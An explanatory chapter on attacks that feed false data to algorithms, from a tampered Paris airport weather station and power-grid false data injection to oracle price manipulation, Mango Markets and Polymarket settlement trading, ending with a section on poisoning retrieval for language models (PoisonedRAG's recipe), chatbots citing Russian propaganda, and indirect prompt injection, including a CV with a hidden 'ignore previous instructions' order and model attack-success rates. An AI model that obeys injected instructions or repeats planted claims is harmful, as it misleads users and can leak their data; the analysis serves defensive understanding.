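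These results are simulated, and drivers on a real road might turn round or call the police. The results still show how much influence an algorithm can give to one report. Twenty false card payments disappear in a bank's daily averages, but this algorithm did not average the reports. The farthest or latest car determined how much green time a whole lane received, and any car could be falsely reported as that one. The researchers recommend checking the messages against sensors that the road authority controls, which could show that the lane was empty.

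### The weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport

On 15 April 2026 the official weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, near Paris, recorded a late-afternoon high of 18.8 degrees C, and the temperature then began to fall as usual. After 9 p.m. the reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. By 10 p.m. it was back at about 16 degrees. A similar jump of about 4 degrees had occurred on the evening of 6 April.

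Both jumps decided bets on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Its Paris contracts paid out based on the highest temperature the airport station recorded each day. On 15 April one trader bet $119 that the high would be above 18 degrees and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The trader got back about $181 for each dollar, so the odds implied a chance of roughly 0.6 per cent. Another bet won about $14,000 on 6 April. People bet nearly $1.4 million over the two days, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount.

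A contract on the daily maximum is especially easy to influence, because a few minutes of high readings can set the result for the whole day. If the reading rises steadily by 5 degrees and falls back within an hour, the day's average changes by only about 0.1 degrees. To raise the average by a full degree, someone would have to keep the sensor warm for much of the day.

People outside the weather service noticed the jumps first. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist, had set his phone to alert him to sudden changes, according to The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*. He watched this station closely because his company certifies data for insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather meets certain conditions. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and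 Baudier Kim, 2026) describes how members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, also reported both jumps to the national weather service, Météo-France. People on the association's forum considered explanations such as user error after the first jump, but the second led them to look at the bets.

The evidence for tampering is strong but circumstantial. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found no similar temperature rise at any nearby station, and the winning bet on 15 April was 20 times larger than the trader's usual one. Humidity at the station also fell sharply, which fits a source of heat near the instruments, because warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. If someone had only changed the temperature reading on a computer, the humidity reading would probably have stayed the same. Forum members suggested a hair dryer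 or a lighter, but nobody has confirmed either.

Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. In a statement to DL News, it cited physical findings on one of its instruments and its analysis of the data, but did not say what it had found. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a July notice from ANJ, France's gambling regulator. The tampering remains alleged, since ANJ named no suspect and said only that the sensors may have been hacked.

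If someone did warm the air, the right instruments correctly measured the air around them, and the mistake was to treat that air as representative of the weather at the airport. If someone interfered with the thermometer itself, the failure came earlier, in the measurement. A signature on the readings would have been valid in both cases.

Polymarket switched its Paris bets to the station at Le Bourget, another airport near the city, on 19 April. It did not reverse the payouts, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Polymarket* (2026). The winners could argue that the contracts entitled them to the money, since they had bet on what the station would record and it did record 22 degrees. Critics pointed out that the new bets still depended on a single provider. Falsifying readings at Charles de Gaulle would no longer affect the bets, but someone could still try the same method at Le Bourget.

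Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings. Warm air is thinner, so an aircraft needs a longer run to take off. A reading that is 5 degrees too high makes the crew allow for more runway than they need, while one that is too low could be dangerous. The gamblers, if they were responsible, needed a false number for one contract and may not have thought about flight safety, but everyone else who used the station received the false number too.

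### Ninety-nine phones in a cart

In February 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart through nearly empty streets. The cart held 99 second-hand smartphones running Google Maps, which estimates traffic partly from the movement of its users' phones. As he walked, the street changed on the map from green to red, the colour for a traffic jam. Google Maps could then have directed drivers away from a road that was nearly empty.

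Weckert has said he got the idea at a May Day demonstration, where the map showed a jam because so many people with phones were moving slowly along the street. Google did not dispute his result and replied that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some countries but hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon".

All three premises seem to hold for each phone. The messages came from real phones, the phones reported the positions they had measured, and they were moving along that street at walking pace. The false conclusion came from combining the reports. Google's program treated slow phones as a sign of slow cars, and Weckert had arranged for 99 phones to move slowly when there were no slow cars.

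Weckert's cart was not an attack on the software, because nobody had altered the computation. It was not an accident either, because he wanted a wrong answer. The demonstration produced similar records, but it was an accident. Whether the cart was an attack on the data depends on whether a faultless model could have recognised it from the same input.

Google's model could perhaps have told the cart from a traffic jam. The 99 phones stayed within a metre or so of each other for the whole walk, while cars in a jam are several metres apart. If Google's records were precise enough to show this difference, they contained the information needed for the right answer, and Weckert had exploited a mistake in the model. The cart would then be closer to an adversarial example, and Google could deal with it by improving the model.

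But satellite positions in a city are often wrong by several metres, and a full bus in a jam also contains many phones that move together. If the records from the cart and the bus look the same, no model can tell them apart without other information. The cart then counts as an attack on the data, like the spammer who clicks "not spam" from 500 accounts. Each record is genuine, but together they misrepresent the traffic because one pedestrian appears 99 times.

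The second description probably fits better, because phone positions are imprecise. Google could count phones that move together as one vehicle, which would defeat a single cart and also count a bus full of passengers correctly. Someone determined to fake a jam could then spread the phones among a few dozen cyclists.

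## Cross-checking sources, and false data that passes the check

Operators often compare several sources because a genuine source can deliver false data. If six price services report about $100 and a seventh reports $1,000, the seventh is probably wrong. Comparison works well against one false source, but badly when all the sources depend on the same thing or when an attacker can change enough readings to make them agree.

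### The median and its hidden premise

Suppose a lender reads the price of a digital token from seven services. Four honest ones report $99, $100, $101 and $102, and an attacker controls the other three. The median is the fourth value once all seven are in order. If the attacker's services all report $1 million, the median is $102, and if they all report zero, it is $99.

The attacker can't move the median outside the range of the honest values, whatever false values he chooses. At least four of the seven values are at or below the median, and only three are false, so at least one honest value is at or below it. For the same reason, at least one honest value is at or above it.

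As in federated learning, a single false value could move the mean by any amount. The median stays within the range of the honest values, but the attacker can still choose where in that range it falls. The difference between $99 and $102 hardly matters to a lender, but it would decide a bet on whether the price is above $101.50. If the attacker gains control of a fourth service, he can set the median to any value.

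The protection therefore depends on no more than three services being wrong at once. People who rely on it usually assume, without saying so, that the services fail independently. If they do, and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, four or more are wrong together about once in 5,200 readings. But if all seven copy their price from the same exchange, they are all wrong whenever the exchange is, or once in 20 readings. Their agreement also makes the wrong price look well confirmed.

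An attacker can exploit this dependence. If one large purchase on the exchange moves the price that all seven services read, he doesn't have to break into four of them. Each service then accurately reports the price it read and can sign its report. News can have the same problem, as when Reuters published the false tariff headline of April 2025 based on CNBC's report.

An operator should count how many separate things an attacker would have to change, which may be far fewer than the number of sources. This requires tracing each source to where its data originates, and checking again when a supplier changes its methods. The thermometers near the Paris weather station were useful because warming the air at one station would not affect the others.

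### Readings that have to fit together

Sensors that measure different things can also be checked against each other if physical laws connect their readings. Power companies use this kind of check in state estimation, where the unknowns are usually the voltage angles at the grid's nodes. These angles describe how far the alternating voltage at one node runs ahead of or behind the voltage at another. The power flowing along a line depends on the difference between the angles at its two ends.

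In a simplified model of the grid, the relation is

z = Hx + e.

Here x lists the n unknown quantities, z the m meter readings, and e the meters' errors. H is a table of known numbers that depend on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Meters normally outnumber the unknowns, so the redundant readings can serve as a check.

The control centre's computer looks for the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. The usual method, least squares, minimises the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and those that the estimate implies. If all the meters are equally precise, the answer is

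x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz,

where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. The differences that remain, z − Hx̂, are the residuals. The computer squares them, adds them up and takes the square root, and it raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers choose τ from the normal errors of the meters, so that honest readings rarely trigger an alarm.

In a small example, three meters measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The true values are 10, 4 and 6, which are consistent with one another. If an attacker changes only the first reading, to 12, the least-squares estimate is x₁ = 11.33 and x₂ = 4.67. The estimated readings are then 11.33, 4.67 and 6.67, so each differs from the actual reading by a residual of about 0.67. The square root of the sum of the squared residuals is 1.15, so a computer with a threshold of 1 raises an alarm. It cannot identify the false reading, however, because all three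 residuals are the same size.

If the attacker also changes the third reading, to 8, the readings are 12, 4 and 8. These fit x₁ = 12 and x₂ = 4, so every residual is zero and there is no alarm. Suppose the third meter measures the flow on a line that can safely carry 7. The staff might then reduce the flow even though the line is carrying only 6. An attacker who did the reverse could hide a real overload.

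### How false readings keep the same residual

Liu, Ning and Reiter, who worked at two universities in North Carolina, published the general form of this attack in 2009. The full proof is in Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. The attacker first chooses c, a list of the errors that he wants in the estimate. He then adds a = Hc to the readings. The computer's new estimate is

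(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

because (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀH cancels out. The new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

These are the old residuals, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, even though the estimate has moved by c. In the example, c is (2, 0), so Hc is (2, 0, 2), the changes that produced the false readings 12, 4 and 8.

Lowering the threshold would only cause more false alarms. The altered readings are those that untampered meters with the same errors would have given if the state of the grid had been x + c. The control centre needs information from another source to reject them. Liu and colleagues mention a method that uses knowledge of which states are likely, though an attacker could respond by choosing a likely state.

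The attacker has to know H, which changes whenever equipment fails or a company takes a line out of service for maintenance. Normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker also has to tamper with the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or alter their readings on the way to the computer.

Liu and colleagues prove that an attack is always possible if the attacker controls more than m − n meters, whichever ones they are. In the example, m − n is 1, so any two of the three meters are enough. In a large grid, fewer meters can be enough, because each node connects to only a few others and an error at one node affects only the meters nearby. In simulations of a standard test network with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, an attacker usually had to control ten meters to put a chosen error into one unknown.

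An attacker who controls too few meters for a perfect attack can still exploit the test's tolerance for ordinary measurement errors. In the three-meter example, an attacker who controls only the first meter can add up to 1.73 to its reading without exceeding the threshold of 1, if the other readings are exact. This moves the estimate of x₁ by up to 1.15. Liu and colleagues found that such attacks had larger effects on large networks than on small ones.

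One defence is to protect from tampering a set of meters whose readings alone determine every unknown. If the attacker can't change the meters for x₁ and x₂, both elements of c must be zero, and he can't change the third reading without failing the check. This takes at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns, or roughly 300 of the 1,122 in the test network. It is much cheaper than protecting them all, but each chosen reading needs protection along its whole path to the estimating computer.

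No power company appears to have publicly confirmed such an attack on a working grid. When intruders caused blackouts in western Ukraine in December 2015, they used the operators' own controls to open circuit breakers, which did not require a false estimate. The simulations used the simplified linear model, which is less accurate for large grids, and Liu and colleagues accept that experienced operators may notice something wrong. Readings can provably pass the residual test and still be false, but how much damage an attacker could do in practice is much less certain.

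### Stuxnet and the replay of normal readings

An attacker who does not know H can produce consistent false readings by recording real ones and replaying them. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, did this at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It infected the industrial controllers that ran equipment for the plant's centrifuges. According to Ralph Langner, a control-systems specialist who analysed the program, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. The operators' screens continued to show normal values.

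A residual test would probably have missed this, because the old readings had all been genuine at the same moment and so were consistent with each other. In the power-grid equations, replaying them shifts the estimate by c = x_old − x_now, and the attacker doesn't have to calculate anything. But he can only show a state that the plant has really been in, and he must replace every reading that would reveal the change.

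Replayed sensor data can also be detected because real measurements contain small random errors that do not repeat. A program that compared each reading with the one 21 seconds earlier would have found identical values. An operator can also make a small, unpredictable change to a valve or motor and check that the sensor readings change in response, since replayed readings would not.

Time stamps inside signed readings stop an outsider who records messages on the network and sends them again later. They would not have stopped Stuxnet, which was already running on the controller and could have made it sign old values with the current time. The plant would have needed a separate gauge whose readings did not pass through the infected controller. Stuxnet was an attack on the software, because it first altered the controller's program, but the operators received false data as a result.

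### Changing a price by trading

A price can be effectively false even if every reported trade took place. This matters for price oracles, services that report outside prices to automated financial contracts. These contracts are programs that lend money or pay out bets without a person's approval, and they act on whatever price they receive.

Some oracles read the price from a trading pool, a program that holds two assets and exchanges one for the other. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000, and its rule is that the product of the two amounts must stay constant. The price is the ratio of the amounts, or $1,000 per token. Ignoring fees, a trader who adds $1,000,000 doubles the dollars in the pool, so the rule leaves only half the tokens:

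2,000,000 × 500 = 1,000 × 1,000,000.

The trader receives 500 tokens, and the price is now 2,000,000/500, or $4,000. Doubling the dollars has quadrupled the price. If nobody else trades first, he can sell the 500 tokens back and recover his whole million.

Suppose a lending contract reads this price and lends up to 75 per cent of the value of a customer's collateral. The attacker already owns another 1,000 tokens, which are really worth $1,000,000. While the price is $4,000, the contract values them at $4,000,000 and lends him $3,000,000. He sells the 500 tokens back to the pool, keeps the loan and abandons the collateral, for a profit of $2,000,000. On many blockchains he can do this in a single transaction with borrowed money, so nobody has a chance to react.

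The usual defence is to average the price over time. If the price is $1,000 for 29 minutes and $4,000 for one minute, the 30-minute average is

(29 × 1,000 + 4,000)/30 = $1,100.

The attack now raises the reported price by 10 per cent instead of 300, and a loan of 75 per cent of $1,100 is worth less than the collateral. To raise the average to $4,000 within one minute, the attacker would have to push the price to $91,000, which takes about $8.5 million instead of $1 million. He would also have to leave his money in the pool for that minute, while other traders could buy tokens elsewhere for $1,000 and sell them to the pool for much more. Even if he spent only $1 million, traders who sold the pool another 500 tokens would take out that million and leave him holding tokens worth $500,000.

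Averaging makes the price lag behind the market, which an attacker can also exploit. If the token really falls from $1,000 to $500 and stays there, the 30-minute average is still $833 ten minutes later. Anyone can then buy a token for $500, borrow $625 against it and never repay the loan. This remains profitable for the first 20 minutes after the fall and requires no manipulation. A lender can reduce the danger by lending a smaller share of the collateral's value, but this makes its loans less useful to honest borrowers.

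Systems that average one market's prices still need to compare them with prices on other markets. On 10 October 2025, during a sudden crash in cryptocurrency prices, the exchange Binance valued some of its customers' collateral at the prices on its own market. This collateral included USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar on other large markets, and Binance's system sold off the positions of customers whose collateral now seemed too small. Binance later paid about $283 million to compensate customers affected by the fall of USDe and two other tokens. Some traders suspected a deliberate attack, but nobody has proved one. Comparing Binance's price with those on other markets would have shown that it was unusual, whether or not anyone had caused it on purpose.

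### Were the Mango Markets trades an attack?

Mango Markets was an automated lending and trading service on a blockchain. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to take both sides of a large bet on the price of Mango's token, MNGO. He then bought MNGO on outside exchanges whose prices Mango's oracle read. Few people traded the token, so his purchases raised its price more than tenfold within about half an hour. One of his accounts then showed an enormous gain, which he used as collateral to borrow about $110 million of other customers' assets. The losing account owed a similar amount, but he could abandon it.

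Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy. His best argument is that none of the data was forged. He bought the tokens with real money on real exchanges, and the oracle reported their prices correctly. A wealthy investor who truly wanted that much MNGO might have placed the same orders and caused the same rise.

But Mango used the price to estimate what it could recover if a borrower failed to repay, and nobody could have sold that much collateral at anything like the price Eisenberg had created. The price accurately reflected recent trades but greatly overstated the collateral's value. His purchases were real, but like a seller who pays for product reviews, he made them to mislead an algorithm. By the definition used here, this was an attack on the data. An investor who placed the same orders because he wanted the tokens would not have been attacking anything, so the classification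 depends on intent, which the price feed doesn't contain.

The courts have not settled whether the trades were lawful. In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. The commodities convictions failed on venue, the rule that prosecutors must bring a case in a district with a sufficient connection to the crime. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the government's claimed connections to New York. A firm working for AscendEX, one of the exchanges Eisenberg had used, had staff in Manhattan who helped to detect the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried to withdraw MNGO. The judge found that neither was an essential part of the alleged crimes, and this venue ruling did not decide whether the trades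 were lawful.

The wire fraud acquittal also depended on venue, but the judge held in addition that Eisenberg had made no false statement to Mango. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge's reasoning that the platform "automatically measured the actual value of his collateral". Mango had no terms of service, and in the judge's view a button marked "borrow" did not amount to a promise to repay.

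The government has appealed. Prosecutors argue that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes repayment, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They also compare Mango's program to the software banks use to approve loans, because people controlled Mango's program and could pause it. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

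Supporters of "code is law" believe that anything a blockchain program permits is allowed. The trial judge's ruling only partly supports them. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court considered Mango's own design when it asked what the platform's users could expect, but it judged the alleged manipulation on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market. On this view, a gap in one program's rules would not excuse a trader for manipulating prices elsewhere.

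From an engineer's point of view, the judge's weakest step is the statement that the platform measured the collateral's "actual value." The platform multiplied a quantity by a recent price, which comes close to the actual value only if the owner could sell without moving the market much. Eisenberg had just shown that this market moved very easily. The acquittal may still be right on the separate question of whether he lied to anyone.

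### The five-minute Bitcoin contracts

Mango's token was obscure, but attackers may also be able to move Bitcoin's price enough to profit. On 12 February 2026 Polymarket, the betting website that had used the Paris weather station, launched five-minute contracts on Bitcoin's price. Each contract pays $1 if the price at the end is at or above the price at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new one opens every five minutes. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found strong signs that traders were buying these contracts and then trading Bitcoin itself in the final seconds to make them pay out.

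The price came from the oracle network Chainlink, which seems well designed to prevent this. Several data companies each calculate an average price across many exchanges, giving more weight to exchanges with more trading. Independent computers each take the median of the companies' figures, and the network takes the median of the computers' results, so one dishonest company or computer could do little to change the price.

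But all the companies watch the same Bitcoin market, so their prices aren't independent, even if the companies may be. Binance is the largest exchange, so a sudden purchase there affects every company's average, and taking the median doesn't remove a change that appears in all of them. Traders who profit from price gaps also move prices on the other exchanges closer to Binance's. The price on Binance was usually within about 0.025 per cent of the oracle's, and in a close round a very small move can decide the result.

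Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance before and after the launch. In the last ten seconds of each five-minute period, the imbalance between buying and selling rose by about 50 per cent relative to the rest of the period. The rise was nearly four times as large in rounds that Polymarket's customers still considered close to even. After those rounds, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth after the others. A price movement caused by real news would be less likely to reverse.

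The researchers then selected the tenth of rounds in which the final imbalance was largest compared with the rest of the round. These 1,613 rounds tended to fall at quiet times, when a given amount of money moves the price further. A side with less than a 10 per cent chance ten seconds before the end won 1 per cent of the time in ordinary rounds, but 34 per cent of the time in selected rounds where a burst of trading favoured it.

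That comparison alone does not prove manipulation, because a large burst of honest trading would also change some results. Dai and colleagues consider one honest motive, hedging, where a firm that has sold contracts buys Bitcoin to limit its losses. They argue that when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price hardly affects the contract's value, so the firm has little to hedge. Hedging would also normally build up during the round instead of arriving in the last ten seconds. These points and the quick reversals make deliberate manipulation the best explanation for much of the trading.

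The estimates of who profited are less certain. Dai and colleagues labelled 821 accounts as manipulators because they traded in at least five of the selected rounds and made at least $2,000 in them. These accounts gained $8.2 million in those rounds, while ordinary customers lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million. Polymarket's records are public, but they do not show who placed the orders on Binance. Some of the 821 may have been lucky, since the researchers selected them for their profits. The $8.2 million also leaves out Polymarket's fees and any losses the manipulators made on their Bitcoin trades.

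Better evidence came from a change in Polymarket's rules. On 7 August 2026 Polymarket began using an average price instead of a single reading, and from 14 August the average for the five-minute contract covered 60 seconds. A price change that lasts for the final ten seconds moves a 60-second average by a sixth of that change. The burst of trading at the end of each round largely disappeared, and results no longer changed more often in rounds that still had a burst than in normal rounds. Dai and colleagues also looked for manipulators who spread their trades over the whole minute and found no sign of them up to the end of October.

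The researchers report that 921 accounts, chosen by the same test from the 79 days before the change, made $7.4 million in that period's suspicious rounds and only $8,000 in the 79 days after the change. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, because accounts chosen for unusually high profits tend to do worse later. The change in trading on Binance is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the accounts.

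Longer contracts also seem to attract less manipulation. When Polymarket introduced a 15-minute contract in October 2025 with the same kind of single-reading rule, the final burst on Binance grew by only about 7 per cent and the price did not reverse afterwards. Dai and colleagues attribute this to Bitcoin having more time to move away from its starting price, which makes a last push less likely to decide the result. That is probably only part of the reason. If prices move randomly, their typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so near-ties should be only about 42 per cent rarer after 15 minutes than after five.

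Averaging had little downside for Polymarket, because a bet can define its result as an average and nobody needs the price at an exact second. If a lender used the same 60-second average, its price would lag behind the market, though by much less than with a 30-minute average. The shorter average would also be easier to manipulate. A token as thinly traded as MNGO might need a longer average than a lender could safely use, and then the lender's safest choice would be not to accept it as collateral.

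## Documents that mislead or instruct a language model

A false price can distort only the calculation that uses it, but a false document can mislead a language model and also contain instructions that the model may follow. Someone who wants a company's assistant to give a wrong answer or send out confidential files may only need to put the right text where the assistant will find it.

### How retrieval works

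On its own, a language model can draw only on its training and on what the user types, so developers often connect it to a search program. When a user asks a question, this program searches a collection of documents, a mailbox or the web and adds the best-matching passages to the question. The model then uses both to write an answer. Developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

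The search program, or retriever, usually converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A common way to measure similarity is to multiply the question's list and a passage's list entry by entry and add up the results. If the question's list is (3, 1), a passage with the list (2, 1) scores 7 and one with (1, 2) scores 5, so the first ranks higher. Real lists have hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same. It takes no account of who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

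Anyone who can write to the collection can therefore write to the model's input. If the collection is a mailbox, anyone who knows the address can do so. A planted document works as soon as the retriever can find it, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a new model.

Planted text can contain false claims, which the model repeats, or hidden instructions, which the model carries out. A model that ignored every instruction in a document could still repeat the document's false claims, so each problem needs its own defence.

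### Five planted texts among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether false texts added to a document collection could mislead a language model. They used three public collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages. For each collection, they chose 100 factual questions and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, such as that Tim Cook ran OpenAI. They then added five short texts per question supporting the wrong answer. Eight models, including GPT-4, answered the questions using the five passages that the retriever ranked highest. Depending on the model and the collection, between 88 and 99 per cent of the responses contained the wrong answer.

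The attacker in this test could not read the collection, use the model or inspect the retriever, and needed only to know the question and be able to add five texts. Each text began with a copy of the question, which made the retriever rank it highly, followed by about 30 words stating the false answer. On the smallest collection, these texts succeeded 97 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the false statement alone and 3 per cent for the copied question alone. Texts that combined the question with a direct order to give the wrong answer succeeded only 62 per cent of the time.

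The scoring made the attack look slightly stronger than it was. A program counted any answer that contained the planted claim as a success, and when people read GPT-4's answers for the smallest collection, the success rate fell from 97 to 92 per cent. The attacker also knew the exact wording of each question, which he usually wouldn't in practice. But Zou and colleagues found that rewording the questions before the search did not provide enough protection. A filter for unnatural text didn't either, presumably because GPT-4 had written the planted passages in fluent English.

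*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only if the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the passages retrieved. In the original test they nearly always did, because on the smallest collection they made up, on average, about 96 per cent of the five passages retrieved for each question. A later defence, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so that a few false passages can't decide the result. Like a median of prices, this fails once the attacker controls most of the sources.

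### Do propaganda sites change chatbots' answers?

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publishes more than three million pro-Russian articles a year in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, suspected the sites were meant for machines because they were so awkward for human readers. It named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming" in February 2025, as it recounts in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* The sites could affect chatbots through training data or web searches.

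A month later Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers. A peer-reviewed audit from the same year, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. Its researchers collected 416 answers by repeatedly putting 13 questions to four chatbots. Five per cent of the answers supported a false claim and 8 per cent cited the network. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing all of them, and for counting answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

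The researchers attributed the citations of the network to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, rather than to manipulation. All 34 answers that cited the network were to narrow questions, mostly about details that only such sites had reported, and none were to the three questions about widely debunked claims. But the two explanations are compatible. A false story is easiest to plant on a subject that nobody else covers, because the retriever finds no correct passages about it. The audit's results are good evidence that the network seldom affected answers about well-known claims, but not that it failed on the obscure subjects where its articles had little competition.

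GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately tested such subjects. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20 per cent. When the researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, its answers ranged from "no evidence" to a plain yes. These figures cover only the most vulnerable questions, so they don't contradict the audit's 5 per cent. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports a study by the think tank Demos in which about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported the claims of a sanctioned Russian outlet, and 52 per cent refuted them.

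*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), the newest and largest study, suggests that both sides concentrated on a small part of the problem. It covers 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6 per cent cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of these citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. Such citations were most common on well-documented topics, which a data void cannot explain. The rate did not rise before the vote, so the researchers mainly blame the way the assistants choose sources in Russian.

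A citation is less harmful than a false answer, and the answers about Latvia were generally factual, although they rarely identified sources as state-owned. Blocking known sites reduces the citations but may not correct the answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, Claude's searches returned those sites for one of 34 answers, down from 30. About as many answers agreed with the false claim as before, though 34 answers are too few to detect a small improvement.

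### Instructions hidden in a document

In indirect prompt injection, a language model reads instructions hidden in a document or web page and follows them. The attacker never has to use the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview.

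An applicant who invents a degree supplies false data. The hidden sentence is closer to an adversarial example, because a model that worked perfectly could detect from the same input that an applicant has no right to set the rules.

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in databases for nearly 30 years. If a website builds a database command by inserting the name a customer types, a customer can make the database run a command of his own by typing it after the name. This attack, called SQL injection, has a reliable remedy. The website first sends the command with a blank in place of the name, so the database determines the command's structure before it receives the customer's text. The database then treats that text only as a name to look up, even if it looks like a command.

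A language model receives the operator's rules, the user's question and the retrieved document as one sequence of tokens, and uses the whole sequence to calculate which token is likely to come next. It has no equivalent of the blank in an SQL query that keeps a user's input separate from the commands. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model learns in training to give the text after one marker more weight than the text after another. This tendency is strong, but the computer does not enforce it as a rule, so an unusual document may overcome it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

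### Can developers tell the model to ignore such instructions?

A rule such as "never follow instructions in a document" may not stop a model from following them, because the rule is itself only more text in the sequence. The rule would be enough if the model could always tell which text came from the document, recognise an instruction however it was phrased, and put the operator's rule first. Developers can improve all three. Microsoft marks untrusted text with a method called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, and OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker. The rule is also too strict, because users often want a model to follow a document, for example when they ask it to install a program according to the manual.

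Developers' own reports from 2026 show how often the three conditions fail:

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
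| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | 1 | 0.21% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's February report, as VentureBeat describes it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark. The last figure is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks and the comparison model 96.23 per cent. OpenAI trained and tested Astra with the same kind of automated attacker, so an attacker with different methods might do better.

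The same model can resist attacks better in some settings than in others. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded. In programming tasks, single attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03 per cent of the time, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The higher rate probably reflects a harder test, in which the attacker adapted its attempts, more than a weaker model.

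Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios (covered in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). This is a big improvement, but if 2.3 per cent of all such situations were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them.

As with the backdoored agents, a low rate per attempt offers less protection when an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

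1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Opus 4.6, with p = 0.178, the formula predicts a 98 per cent chance of at least one successful attack in 20 attempts. The measured rate was only 78.6 per cent after 200, so the attempts were not independent, and almost every attack failed on some tasks. The formula therefore overstates the risk to a single well-protected target.

An attacker with many targets needs only some of the attacks to work. If he sends one hostile email to each of 100,000 people, and a model that fails against 0.2 per cent of attacks reads them all, he can expect about 200 successes. This estimate holds even if the model's failures are correlated, but it assumes that his emails are as effective as the attacks in the benchmark. If he can buy access to the same assistant, he can also practise on his own account, where the victim's security staff won't see his failed attempts.

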